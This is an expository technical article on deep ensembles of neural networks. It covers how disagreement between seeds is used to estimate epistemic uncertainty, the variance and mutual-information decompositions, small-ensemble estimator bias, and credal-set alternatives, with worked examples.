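# Deep ensembles and epistemic uncertainty from random weight initialisation

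## What a deep ensemble is and what it is meant to measure

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share one architecture and one training dataset and differ only in the random seed of their training runs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in this process, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. The ensemble has M networks, called members. Users average the members' outputs to get a prediction and treat the spread of the outputs as a sign of how uncertain that prediction is.

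Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, working at the AI company DeepMind, gave the method its present form in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016); later work usually cites the 2017 conference version. The method requires M complete training runs but little else, and it has become a standard baseline for comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an engineering study, says most of the field regards it as the strongest practical baseline.

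### Two kinds of uncertainty

A small problem from the 1990s shows why anyone would want the spread. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, drew 50 training points with inputs x between −1 and 1 and targets

$$t = \sin(\pi x)\cos(5\pi x/4) + \text{noise}.$$

The density of the 50 inputs was |x|, so they were concentrated near the two ends of the range and sparse in the middle. On average, only two lie within 0.2 of zero, compared with ten if they were spread evenly. There are no inputs outside the range from −1 to 1.

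The target at x = 0 is uncertain for two unrelated reasons. The first is noise. Heskes gave it a variance of 0.01 at that input, a standard deviation of 0.1, so even someone who knew the curve exactly would miss by about 0.1. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to randomness in the outcome, given the inputs the model sees. The second reason is that the 50 points don't determine the curve exactly. Many smooth curves pass close to the crowded points at the ends but differ in the middle. Uncertainty about which of them is right is epistemic, which means that it comes from limited data or knowledge and could in principle shrink. A thousand more measurements near zero would locate the curve there precisely but would not reduce the noise.

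The words "in principle" are needed because the data that would reduce epistemic uncertainty may have to come from somewhere other than the source of the training data. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a very simple case to show that this is too loose. All training data sit at one input, X = 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at a second input, X = 1, equals a hidden bit unrelated to anything at X = 0. A million further examples at X = 0 leave the uncertainty about the hidden bit at one full bit, while a single observation at X = 1 removes it. The same holds in Heskes's problem for a query at x = 1.5, because more draws from the same source will slowly fill the thin region around zero but never reach 1.5.

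Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. If part of Heskes's noise came from an unrecorded second variable, a model could learn that part once the variable was recorded.

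### Why one network is not enough

An ordinary network trained once gives a single curve. It returns a number at both x = 0 and x = 0.9, but the user can't tell from these numbers that the nearby data determined the prediction at 0.9 and hardly constrained the one at 0.

Giving the network a second output, for the variance of the noise, helps only with aleatoric uncertainty. Training fits that output to the residuals, the gaps between predictions and observed targets. Regions without observations have no residuals, so the predicted variance there is an extrapolation of the fitted function. Heskes compared intervals based only on a noise estimate with intervals that also included the variation among 25 small networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data. Beyond the ends of the data, the noise-only intervals stayed roughly constant in width, while the ensemble's intervals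 kept widening. The ensemble's intervals were also wider around zero, where the data were thin.

Heskes also reported coverage. Intervals that should have contained 68% of new points contained 65% with the ensemble method and 58% with the simpler one. Most of that difference came from a separate improvement, the use of held-out data to estimate the noise, so the figures are weak evidence of the value of the spread itself. The shape of the intervals is better evidence, but it comes from resampling the data and not from changing the seed alone.

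Dietterich, in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, a review from 2000, puts the underlying difficulty in terms of search. A learning algorithm looks through a space of hypotheses for one that fits. When the data are few compared with the size of the space, many different hypotheses fit equally well, and the algorithm returns one of them. What a user needs for epistemic uncertainty is some account of the others. (Some networks get at this in one pass, for instance by measuring how far an input lies from the training data, but they need special construction.)

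### The Bayesian answer

Bayesian statistics supplies such an account. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights w that states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data D. Each setting's prior probability is multiplied by the probability that the setting gives to the observed targets, and the result, after rescaling, is the posterior, p(w | D). A network whose weights have a posterior is a Bayesian neural network. To predict the target y at an input x, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

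$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

This is the Bayesian model average. In Heskes's problem, the posterior would give substantial probability to many curves that agree near the ends and differ in the middle. Averaging their predictive distributions would by itself give a wide distribution at x = 0 and a narrower one at x = 0.9.

The data hardly distinguish between curves in the gap, so the prior largely determines how far the curves can stray there. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that priors chosen for convenience can produce unreasonable uncertainties. The average also relies on one of the hypotheses being true. As the data grow, the posterior usually settles on a single hypothesis, and Dietterich observes that the ensemble then effectively shrinks to one member.

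Nobody can compute the integral for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, often a single Gaussian, to the posterior. In its common form, it gives every weight a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters. Monte Carlo dropout repeats each prediction many times with one network, switching off a random selection of units each time, and treats the variation among the predictions as if it came from a posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a long trajectory through the space of weights and, given enough time, draws from the true posterior. It needs so much computation that, with modern networks, it is mainly used as a reference. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the approximations that need less computation often differ from it substantially.

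### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They called the method non-Bayesian, and it has no prior or posterior.

The network must output a probability distribution. For classification it already does, since the last layer gives a probability for each class. For regression, where the target is a number, the network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which define a Gaussian. A smooth function keeps the variance positive, and adding a small constant (the paper's suggested value is one millionth) keeps it away from zero.

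The loss, the quantity that training drives down, must come from a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known, and it is proper if the forecaster's best expected score comes from stating the true probabilities. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a forecast of p for heads. Under the logarithmic score the expected value is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7, so there is nothing to gain from exaggeration or from hedging. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is this same rule with the sign reversed. For regression the corresponding loss is the negative log-likelihood of the Gaussian, up to a constant:

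$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

The first term increases with the predicted variance, while the second penalises an error more heavily when the predicted variance is small. For an error of size r, the sum is smallest at σ² = r², so the network learns the size of the noise from its own errors. Squared-error loss has no variance term, so it does not train the network to predict the variance.

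A deep ensemble consists of M networks, each trained on the entire dataset from its own random starting weights and with its own shuffling of the examples. The networks do not interact, so they can train in parallel on separate machines. The recommended default is M = 5.

At prediction time every member counts equally. If member m predicts the distribution pₘ, the ensemble predicts the plain average

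$$\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_M}{M}.$$

In classification, this means averaging the class probabilities. In regression, the result is a mixture of M Gaussians, which the paper replaces with a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

The original method also included adversarial training as an optional step. For each training example, it makes a copy with every input shifted slightly, by default 1% of its range, in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on both. This was meant to smooth the predictions around the training points. The paper's main regression results leave the step out because it changed them very little. In image classification, it helped at every ensemble size on one dataset of digits. On another, it helped a single network slightly, and the effect shrank as more networks were added. Later work mostly dropped it, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles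 without it.

Some later ensembles also omit the recipe's variance output. The crash-simulation study trained ten such networks with seeds 0 to 9, which set both the starting weights and the order of the data, and drew a band of two standard deviations around their mean. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for computationally demanding engineering simulations, uses the same reduced form and warns that the spread then covers only epistemic disagreement and is not a calibrated error interval. Results from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues support this warning. On a dataset of song release years, their 80% intervals built only from the spread of five squared-error networks contained about 20% of the test observations.

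### From committees to seeds

Averaging several networks is much older than the 2016 paper, and for most of its history the purpose was accuracy. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that a group of similar networks could reduce the error that remained after careful tuning of a single one. If three classifiers independently err on 30% of cases each, a majority vote errs on about 22%, but if all three make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than one classifier. Members therefore have to disagree to be useful, and much of the research of the 1990s was on ways to make them disagree.

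Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, turned this into an identity. At any input, with squared error and equal weights,

error of the average = average error of the members − variance of the members around their average.

They called the last term the ambiguity. It can be computed without labels, and because the left-hand side cannot be negative, it can never exceed the members' average error. So where the members disagree strongly, their average error must be large. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose new training data. They trained five networks on a square wave, adding one example at a time, and each time chose the input on which the networks disagreed most from 800 random candidates. The ensemble ended with a lower error than one trained on randomly chosen examples. Disagreement is still used this way today, to find where data are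 missing. However, low ambiguity does not imply low error, because the members may agree on a wrong answer.

Another line of work got its randomness from the data. The bootstrap is a statistical method that imitates drawing a new dataset by sampling from the existing one with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Paass (1992), in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, applied it to the predictive distribution of neural networks. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, trained one predictor on each resample and averaged them, which he called bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. Bagging helps with unstable learners, whose results change greatly when the data changes slightly, and Breiman counted neural networks among them. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*,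 found that bootstrap methods gave the best standard errors for network predictions, partly because they also captured the variation due to starting weights.

At that time, changing only the starting weights looked like the weaker option. Dietterich describes it as perhaps the most common way to build a network ensemble, but cites a study by Parmanto, Munro and Doyle that compared three methods on one synthetic and two medical datasets. Leaving out a different part of the data for each network worked best, bagging came second, and changing only the starting weights came last.

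### The case against the bootstrap

For deep networks the order reversed, and the explanation starts with how much data a bootstrap sample leaves out. The sample consists of N draws with replacement from N examples, so the probability that it omits a given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. A bagged network therefore trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

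Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, measured how much this lowers accuracy in image classification. They built ensembles of four or five networks in three ways: with different starting weights and the full data, with identical starting weights and resampled data, and with different starting weights and resampled data. The table gives the percentage of test images that each ensemble classified correctly.

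| Dataset and network | Single network | New starting weights | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.06 | 80.72 | 78.40 | 78.95 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.19 | 66.51 | 62.11 | 61.73 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.79 | 59.94 | 57.46 | 57.39 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.90 | 64.08 | 55.02 | 60.51 |

New starting weights gave the highest accuracy in every row, and in the last row the bagged ensemble did worse than a single network. The "New starting weights" and "Both" ensembles differ only in the resampling, which lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 4.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues then tested whether the missing examples or the duplicated ones caused the drop. They trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the set, with no duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the missing examples were the main cause. They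 suggest that shallow models need the bootstrap because different starting weights do not make them differ enough, while deep networks have so many weights that different starting points are sufficient, and they need all the data they can get.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also decided against bagging because it had worsened their results. They found that random starting weights and random shuffling of the data were enough for good performance. They presented their work as the first to examine such ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty rather than to improve accuracy, and reported scores that matched or beat those of Monte Carlo dropout.

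Varying only the seeds has a drawback that accuracy tables do not show. The spread of a bootstrap ensemble has a statistical rationale, which Heskes calls the crux of the method. The resamples stand in for other datasets that could have been collected, so the spread estimates how much the answer depends on which points happened to be sampled. Members that differ only in their seeds all see the same points. Their spread shows how much the answer depends on randomness in training, and we lack an argument for why this should equal, or even track, the uncertainty due to limited data.

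*Lost in the Folds* (2026) finds that several recent studies of medical image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours in scans, used the term "deep ensemble" for models left over from cross-validation. In cross-validation each model trains on a different portion of the data, so disagreement between the models reflects differences in the data as well as in the seed. Only a few of the studies it reviews met the strict definition, which requires identical data and independent seeds.

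### What the disagreement is supposed to show

Intuitively, disagreement between seeds should still track epistemic uncertainty. All members have to fit the same training points, so they agree near them. Where there is no training data, nothing forces them to agree, and networks with different initial weights can make different predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby made this argument for their ambiguity, reasoning that if every member has a low training error, a point of strong disagreement cannot lie close to a training example. The crash-simulation study similarly describes disagreement between seeds as reflecting "genuine ambiguity in what the training data can determine".

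The argument gives a reason for disagreement to be small near the data, but none for it to have the right size elsewhere. How much the members disagree in a gap in the data may depend on the scale of the starting weights, the architecture and when training stops, none of which reflects what the data leave undetermined. Members with a common bias may not disagree at all, since strongly biased networks, as Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out, implement very similar functions and so agree even on inputs outside the training set. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the epistemic uncertainty of a deep ensemble as disagreement induced by random initialisation, which identifies the cause of the disagreement but doesn't establish what it measures. Young goes further and concludes that disagreement "tracks the training procedure rather than the epistemic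 term".

Both sides accept that the seed causes the members to disagree, but they differ on whether this disagreement measures what the data leave undetermined.

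## Computing the predictive mean, variance and disagreement

Disagreement between ensemble members is usually measured by a mutual information in classification and by a variance in regression. If we pick a member at random and then draw an outcome from its predicted distribution, part of the variation in the outcome comes from the choice of member and the rest comes from the draw. Both measures capture the part that comes from the choice of member.

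### The variance split in regression

At a given input, member m predicts a Gaussian with mean μₘ and variance σₘ². The ensemble's prediction is the equal-weight mixture of these M Gaussians, and its mean is the average of the members' means:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m.$$

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For a single Gaussian the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ², so for the mixture it is the mean of those M numbers. Subtracting μ*² gives the formula that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use:

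$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right)-\mu_*^2.$$

The average of the μₘ² minus μ*² is just the variance of the member means, which allows a more informative arrangement:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the average of the members' variances, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the members' means, which researchers interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

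Suppose five members predict means of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 2.2, with variances of 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.15. The predictive mean is 2.2, and the variances average 0.25, which is the aleatoric part. The member means deviate from 2.2 by −0.2, 0.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 0, and their squared deviations average 0.08, which is the epistemic part. The total variance is therefore 0.33, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.57, and disagreement accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance.

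The decomposition is exact, but labelling its terms aleatoric and epistemic is an interpretation. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, decline to call the disagreement term epistemic because the formula doesn't refer to training data or to the effect of adding more. The aleatoric label can also be wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* uses data from deterministic simulations, where the same input always produces the same output, so a variance fitted to the residuals cannot be noise. The paper describes it as model discrepancy. *Position* (2025) shows the same problem in a deep ensemble, where an error shared by all members ends up in the aleatoric term.

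### What a single Gaussian leaves out

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance because a Gaussian's quantiles are easy to compute. This does little harm in the example above, where the member means lie within 0.4 of their average and the members' standard deviations are around 0.5, so the mixture has a single peak.

The approximation is inaccurate when the members' predictions fall into separate groups. If one member predicts a mean of 0 and another a mean of 10, each with variance 1, the matching Gaussian has mean 5 and variance 26. It gives a probability of about 16% to outcomes between 4 and 6, while the mixture gives them about 0.003%. An engineer who plans for the Gaussian's most likely value, 5, would therefore be planning for an outcome that is very unlikely under both members' predictions.

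The single Gaussian also doesn't show how much of the variance is noise and how much is disagreement between the networks. A total variance of 0.33 could be the sum of 0.25 and 0.08, or it could be entirely noise, so anyone who wants to know where more data would help has to keep the two terms separate.

### How the learned variance can go wrong

The aleatoric term depends on the members' predicted variances, and training with negative log-likelihood can make both these and the predicted means inaccurate. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the curve y = 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. (Heteroscedastic noise varies in size with the input.) With squared-error loss, a network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With negative log-likelihood,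 it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates and predicted a large variance there. Other optimisers and architectures gave the same result.

The explanation is in the gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is

$$\frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^2(x)}.$$

At first the network fits something close to a straight line and raises its variance to match the large residuals. Once part of the curve begins to fit, the predicted variance there shrinks and the examples there gain weight. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01 in one region and 0.3 in another, an error of a given size counts 900 times as much in the first. Training then improves the fit mainly where it is already good. Seitzer and colleagues express the weighting as a probability of sampling each point. For points in the badly fitted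 region, this probability fell to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

The same pattern appeared in data on a sliding object, where the neglected examples were the physical interactions that mattered most. If all the members of an ensemble converge on the same poor fit, they will predict a large variance but hardly disagree. Splitting the uncertainty into predicted variance and disagreement will then attribute the error to noise in the target, even though the members have failed to learn the function.

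Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a weight, σ^(2β), which is treated as a constant during the update. Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They found 0.5 was generally the best compromise. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes other remedies, including one that trains the mean first and then alternates between mean and variance.

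Even with reweighting, a variance fitted to the training residuals comes out too small, because a network's errors tend to be smaller on its own training examples than on new ones. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tried β-NLL on a related task, inferring the unknown parameters behind simulated data. The predictions remained overconfident, and β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the gap in test log-likelihood to a method that fits the variance to residuals on held-out data.

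Even an imperfect learned variance can be better than none. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed this on 20 training points from y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3. They compared networks that learned a variance with a common shortcut at the time, using the spread of five networks trained on squared error. On their plots of three-standard-deviation bands, the spread alone was clearly the worse measure of uncertainty. An ensemble of five networks with learned variances did best, especially far from the data.

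The test is a visual comparison on one small dataset. As with the song release years, a band built from the spread alone omits the noise, which here has a variance of 9, so the band should be too narrow even if the spread captured the epistemic uncertainty perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show whether the epistemic term is the right size.

### Estimating the spread from a few members

Five members are a small sample of the networks that a training procedure could produce. Suppose the predicted mean at some input varies from seed to seed with variance τ². The average of M members also varies, with variance τ²/M, and it lies closer to those particular members than the long-run average does. The expected squared deviation from it is therefore

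$$\tau^2-\frac{\tau^2}{M}=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\tau^2.$$

Dividing the sum of squares by M thus understates the spread by a factor of (M − 1)/M, which is 0.8 for five members. Dividing by M − 1 corrects this and changes the 0.08 in the example to 0.10. The divisor M is still right for the variance of the mixture of these five members, which is exactly 0.33, while 0.10 is an estimate of how much the prediction would vary over all seeds. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* uses M − 1 for its repeated dropout predictions.

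The correction removes the bias but not the sampling error, which is much larger. If the member means are roughly Gaussian, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}.$$

For normally distributed predictions, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is about 71% with five members, 47% with ten and 20% with fifty. In the example, a 95% confidence interval for the epistemic variance runs from about 0.04 to 0.83. The five predictions are therefore compatible with an epistemic variance much smaller than the noise variance of 0.25, or more than three times as large as it.

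Small samples can also inflate an uncertainty component. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) averages the five members of each of several climate models and measures the variance between these averages. Each average contains a fifth of the variance between members of the same model, so the measured variance between models is too large by that amount on average. Subtracting the excess reduced the estimated model uncertainty but didn't change the study's qualitative conclusions. The same correction is necessary when estimating how much architecture matters from five seeds of each of several architectures.

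### The entropy split in classification

A classifier's prediction is a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_C for C classes, and the usual measure of its uncertainty is entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c.$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has zero entropy, and one split equally between two classes has an entropy of log 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or one bit.

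Write p̄ for the average of the members' predictions. The entropy of p̄ measures total uncertainty, and the average of the members' entropies plays the aleatoric role. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{c}p_{m,c}\log\frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar p_c}.$$

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio on the right shows that the two forms are equal. The terms in log pₘ,c average to minus the mean entropy of the members. In the remaining terms, averaging over members replaces pₘ,c with p̄_c, which gives the entropy of the average. The inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of member m from the average, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so mutual information is zero exactly when all members make the same prediction.

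Two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), as two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5). The total entropy is therefore 0.69 nats for both pairs. Each member of the first pair has an entropy of 0.33 nats, which leaves a mutual information of 0.37 nats. Each member of the second pair has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is zero. A user who sees only the averaged prediction cannot tell whether the members made confident but opposite predictions or both gave the two outcomes equal probability.

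Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ranked images by disagreement using the sum of the KL divergences, which equals M times the mutual information. When they showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Disagreement was low because the letter resembled the training data, even though any digit label for it would be wrong.

### Mutual information from few members

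Mutual information estimated from a few members is too low on average, for much the same reason as the variance. Suppose half of all seeds lead to the prediction (0.9, 0.1) and the other half to (0.1, 0.9). Over all seeds, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. An ensemble of two has a 50% chance of containing two members with the same prediction, in which case the estimate is zero, so the expected estimate is 0.18 nats. With five members, it is about 0.30.

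Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the exact size of the shortfall as the expected KL divergence between the average prediction of the M members and the average over all possible members. The aleatoric estimate doesn't have this bias because it is a plain average of the members' entropies. The whole error comes from the estimate of total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average prediction. With only a few members, that average fluctuates, and because entropy is concave, the fluctuations lower the estimate on average.

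No fixed multiplier such as M/(M − 1) repairs this in general. Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn and extrapolates from the change:

$$I_{\text{JK}}=M\,I_M-\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i}I_{-i}.$$

Here I₋ᵢ is the estimate without member i. The formula needs no further training and cancels the part of the bias proportional to 1/M. In experiments with image classifiers, it kept the average estimate nearly constant as the ensemble grew, except when there were fewer members than classes. For a single input, the corrected estimate can be far too high. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.74 nats, above the two-class maximum of 0.69.

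A small ensemble also limits the values that mutual information can take. Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of members, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 classes, five members can therefore reach at most 1.61 nats, whereas the limit from the classes alone would be 6.91 nats. If all five members are completely certain, the lowest value above zero is 0.50 nats, which occurs when one member picks a different class from the other four.

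The restriction matters most for confident networks. Suppose four members give the first class a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. All the uncertainty comes from the one member that differs, yet the aleatoric part is 0.065 nats and the epistemic part is 0.033. Christensen and colleagues prove for two classes, and conjecture for more, that in this range no other arrangement of the members gives a lower aleatoric part for the same total. The aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part when the ensemble is nearly certain, whatever the source of the uncertainty. They found that many predictions of larger image classifiers lay in this region, which they offer as a partial explanation for why measured epistemic uncertainty declines as networks grow. A low ratio of epistemic to total uncertainty may therefore reflect the number of members more than the state of knowledge.

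### Objections to mutual information

Enough ensemble members would remove the problems described so far, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information would still be the wrong measure. They list properties that a measure of ignorance should have and check whether mutual information violates them.

Wimmer and colleagues' main example is a two-class problem in which a learner has a distribution over θ, the true probability of the positive class. With no knowledge of θ, this distribution might be uniform from 0 to 1, which gives a mutual information of 0.28 bits and an aleatoric part of 0.72 bits. A second learner has a distribution with half its mass on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, which represents certainty that the input fully determines the class but not knowledge of which class it is. Its mutual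 information is 1 bit, the maximum. The second distribution represents more knowledge, since it rules out every value in between, yet its epistemic score is higher. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

The score ranks the two cases correctly for the narrower purpose of choosing which example to label next, which is why Houlsby and colleagues originally proposed it. One observed label removes all the uncertainty about θ in the second case but leaves most of it in the first. A user who wants to know how little the model knows has more reason to object to the ranking.

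Another complaint about mutual information is that it depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. Wimmer and colleagues compare beliefs spread evenly over the equally wide ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.45 to 0.85. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but integrating directly gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is small here. It is larger near 0 and 1. If two members predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for a class, the mutual information is 0.020 nats, but if they predict 0.79 and 0.99, it is 0.062 nats.

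Alamri and colleagues reply that this follows from the choice of loss. They show that the entropy split and the variance split are one law of total variance under two different losses. Logarithmic loss leads to mutual information and squared error to the variance of the predictions. For two classes, with p̄ now standing for the average probability of the first class, the measures are related by

$$I\approx\frac{\text{variance of the predictions}}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

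and the denominator shrinks towards either end of the scale. Under logarithmic loss, the difference between 0.79 and 0.99 really is more costly than the difference between 0.4 and 0.6. Anyone who insists that a shift should leave the score unchanged has in effect chosen squared error, since they prove that only quadratic losses have this property. The reply explains the behaviour and gives users a basis for choosing a measure. It doesn't rescue the label "epistemic", which Alamri and colleagues reject too.

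Mutual information cannot fall when the members' predictions spread out around an unchanged average. It equals the total entropy minus the members' average entropy. The total stays fixed because the average prediction does, and the members' average entropy cannot rise because entropy is concave. Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information violates the requirement that epistemic uncertainty should rise under such a spread, but their example also moves the average, from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not show a violation.

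Their criticism of the sum itself is harder to answer. Before any data arrive, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two maximums are equal and the aleatoric part is the difference, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the outcome is noisy. So the ideal epistemic and aleatoric measures cannot sum to the ideal total during learning. The entropy split always adds up because its aleatoric term is only an average over the learner's current guesses, which change as data come in.

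Wimmer and colleagues saw this in experiments with ten-member ensembles trained on between 1% and 100% of the available images. The amount of training data doesn't change the true noise, so the aleatoric estimate should have risen towards a constant or stayed level, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they reduced the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric part rose, while the epistemic part stayed close to zero. These experiments test the measure and the ensemble together. If members make the same mistakes when trained on little data, mutual information will be low, and so will any other measure of disagreement. Under the same measure, a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian posterior around a single trained network, often divided the uncertainty quite differently, which suggests that the results depend partly on the ensemble.

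### Pairwise divergences and credal sets

Some alternatives change only the formula applied to the members' predictions. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With squared error, the pair that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for a class has a total uncertainty of 0.25, with 0.16 from disagreement and 0.09 from the members' own uncertainty. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) uses the mean KL divergence over all pairs of members, whereas mutual information compares each member with their average. The pairwise measure is never smaller than mutual information and is more sensitive to disagreement.

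Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the pairwise KL divergence has no upper limit, so one member that gives a class almost zero probability can dominate the result. They describe a variant based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded version of the KL divergence, which is more stable but less sensitive. For all pairwise measures, the number of comparisons grows with the square of M, which is trivial for five members but becomes significant for large ensembles.

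A more radical alternative to averaging over members is to form a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions with no weights for how likely each one is. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes two ways to build one from an ensemble. The first takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class and includes every distribution within those limits. The second includes only weighted averages of the members' predictions, which gives a smaller set. If two members predict (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is in the first set but not the second, because no weighted average of the two predictions equals it.

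The table compares the measures for two members and two classes. Mutual information and pairwise KL are in nats. The last column is the width of the credal interval, the gap between the lowest and highest probability for the first class.

| Probabilities for the first class | Variance | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
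| 0.79 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 2.25 | 0.98 |

Credal sets address part of Wimmer and colleagues' criticism, because the aleatoric part no longer has to be one number. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) treats the aleatoric part as the set of values that occur within the credal set. For the pair 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy can be anything from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, and this range is a better summary than the average of 0.33. Reducing the credal set to a single epistemic score is harder. The same study cites earlier work that found the set's volume, the obvious candidate, to be of limited use with more than two classes.

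Intervals built from extremes also depend on the size of the ensemble, because an additional member can widen the interval but never narrow it. If predictions are roughly Gaussian across seeds, the expected gap between the lowest and the highest is 2.3 standard deviations for five members and 4.5 for fifty, so widths from ensembles of different sizes are not comparable. A single poorly trained member can also widen the interval, so some methods discard outliers. Building a credal set from an ensemble still requires training several networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) tries to avoid this by working from an existing model.

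These formulas add no information beyond the members' predictions. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out that the width of a credal set built from an ordinary deep ensemble still comes only from the random seeds. Its method therefore changes the training. Each member learns from a different share of the examples, ranging from the half with the highest loss to all of them, to imitate different degrees of distribution shift. The method outperformed both deep ensembles and earlier credal methods at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

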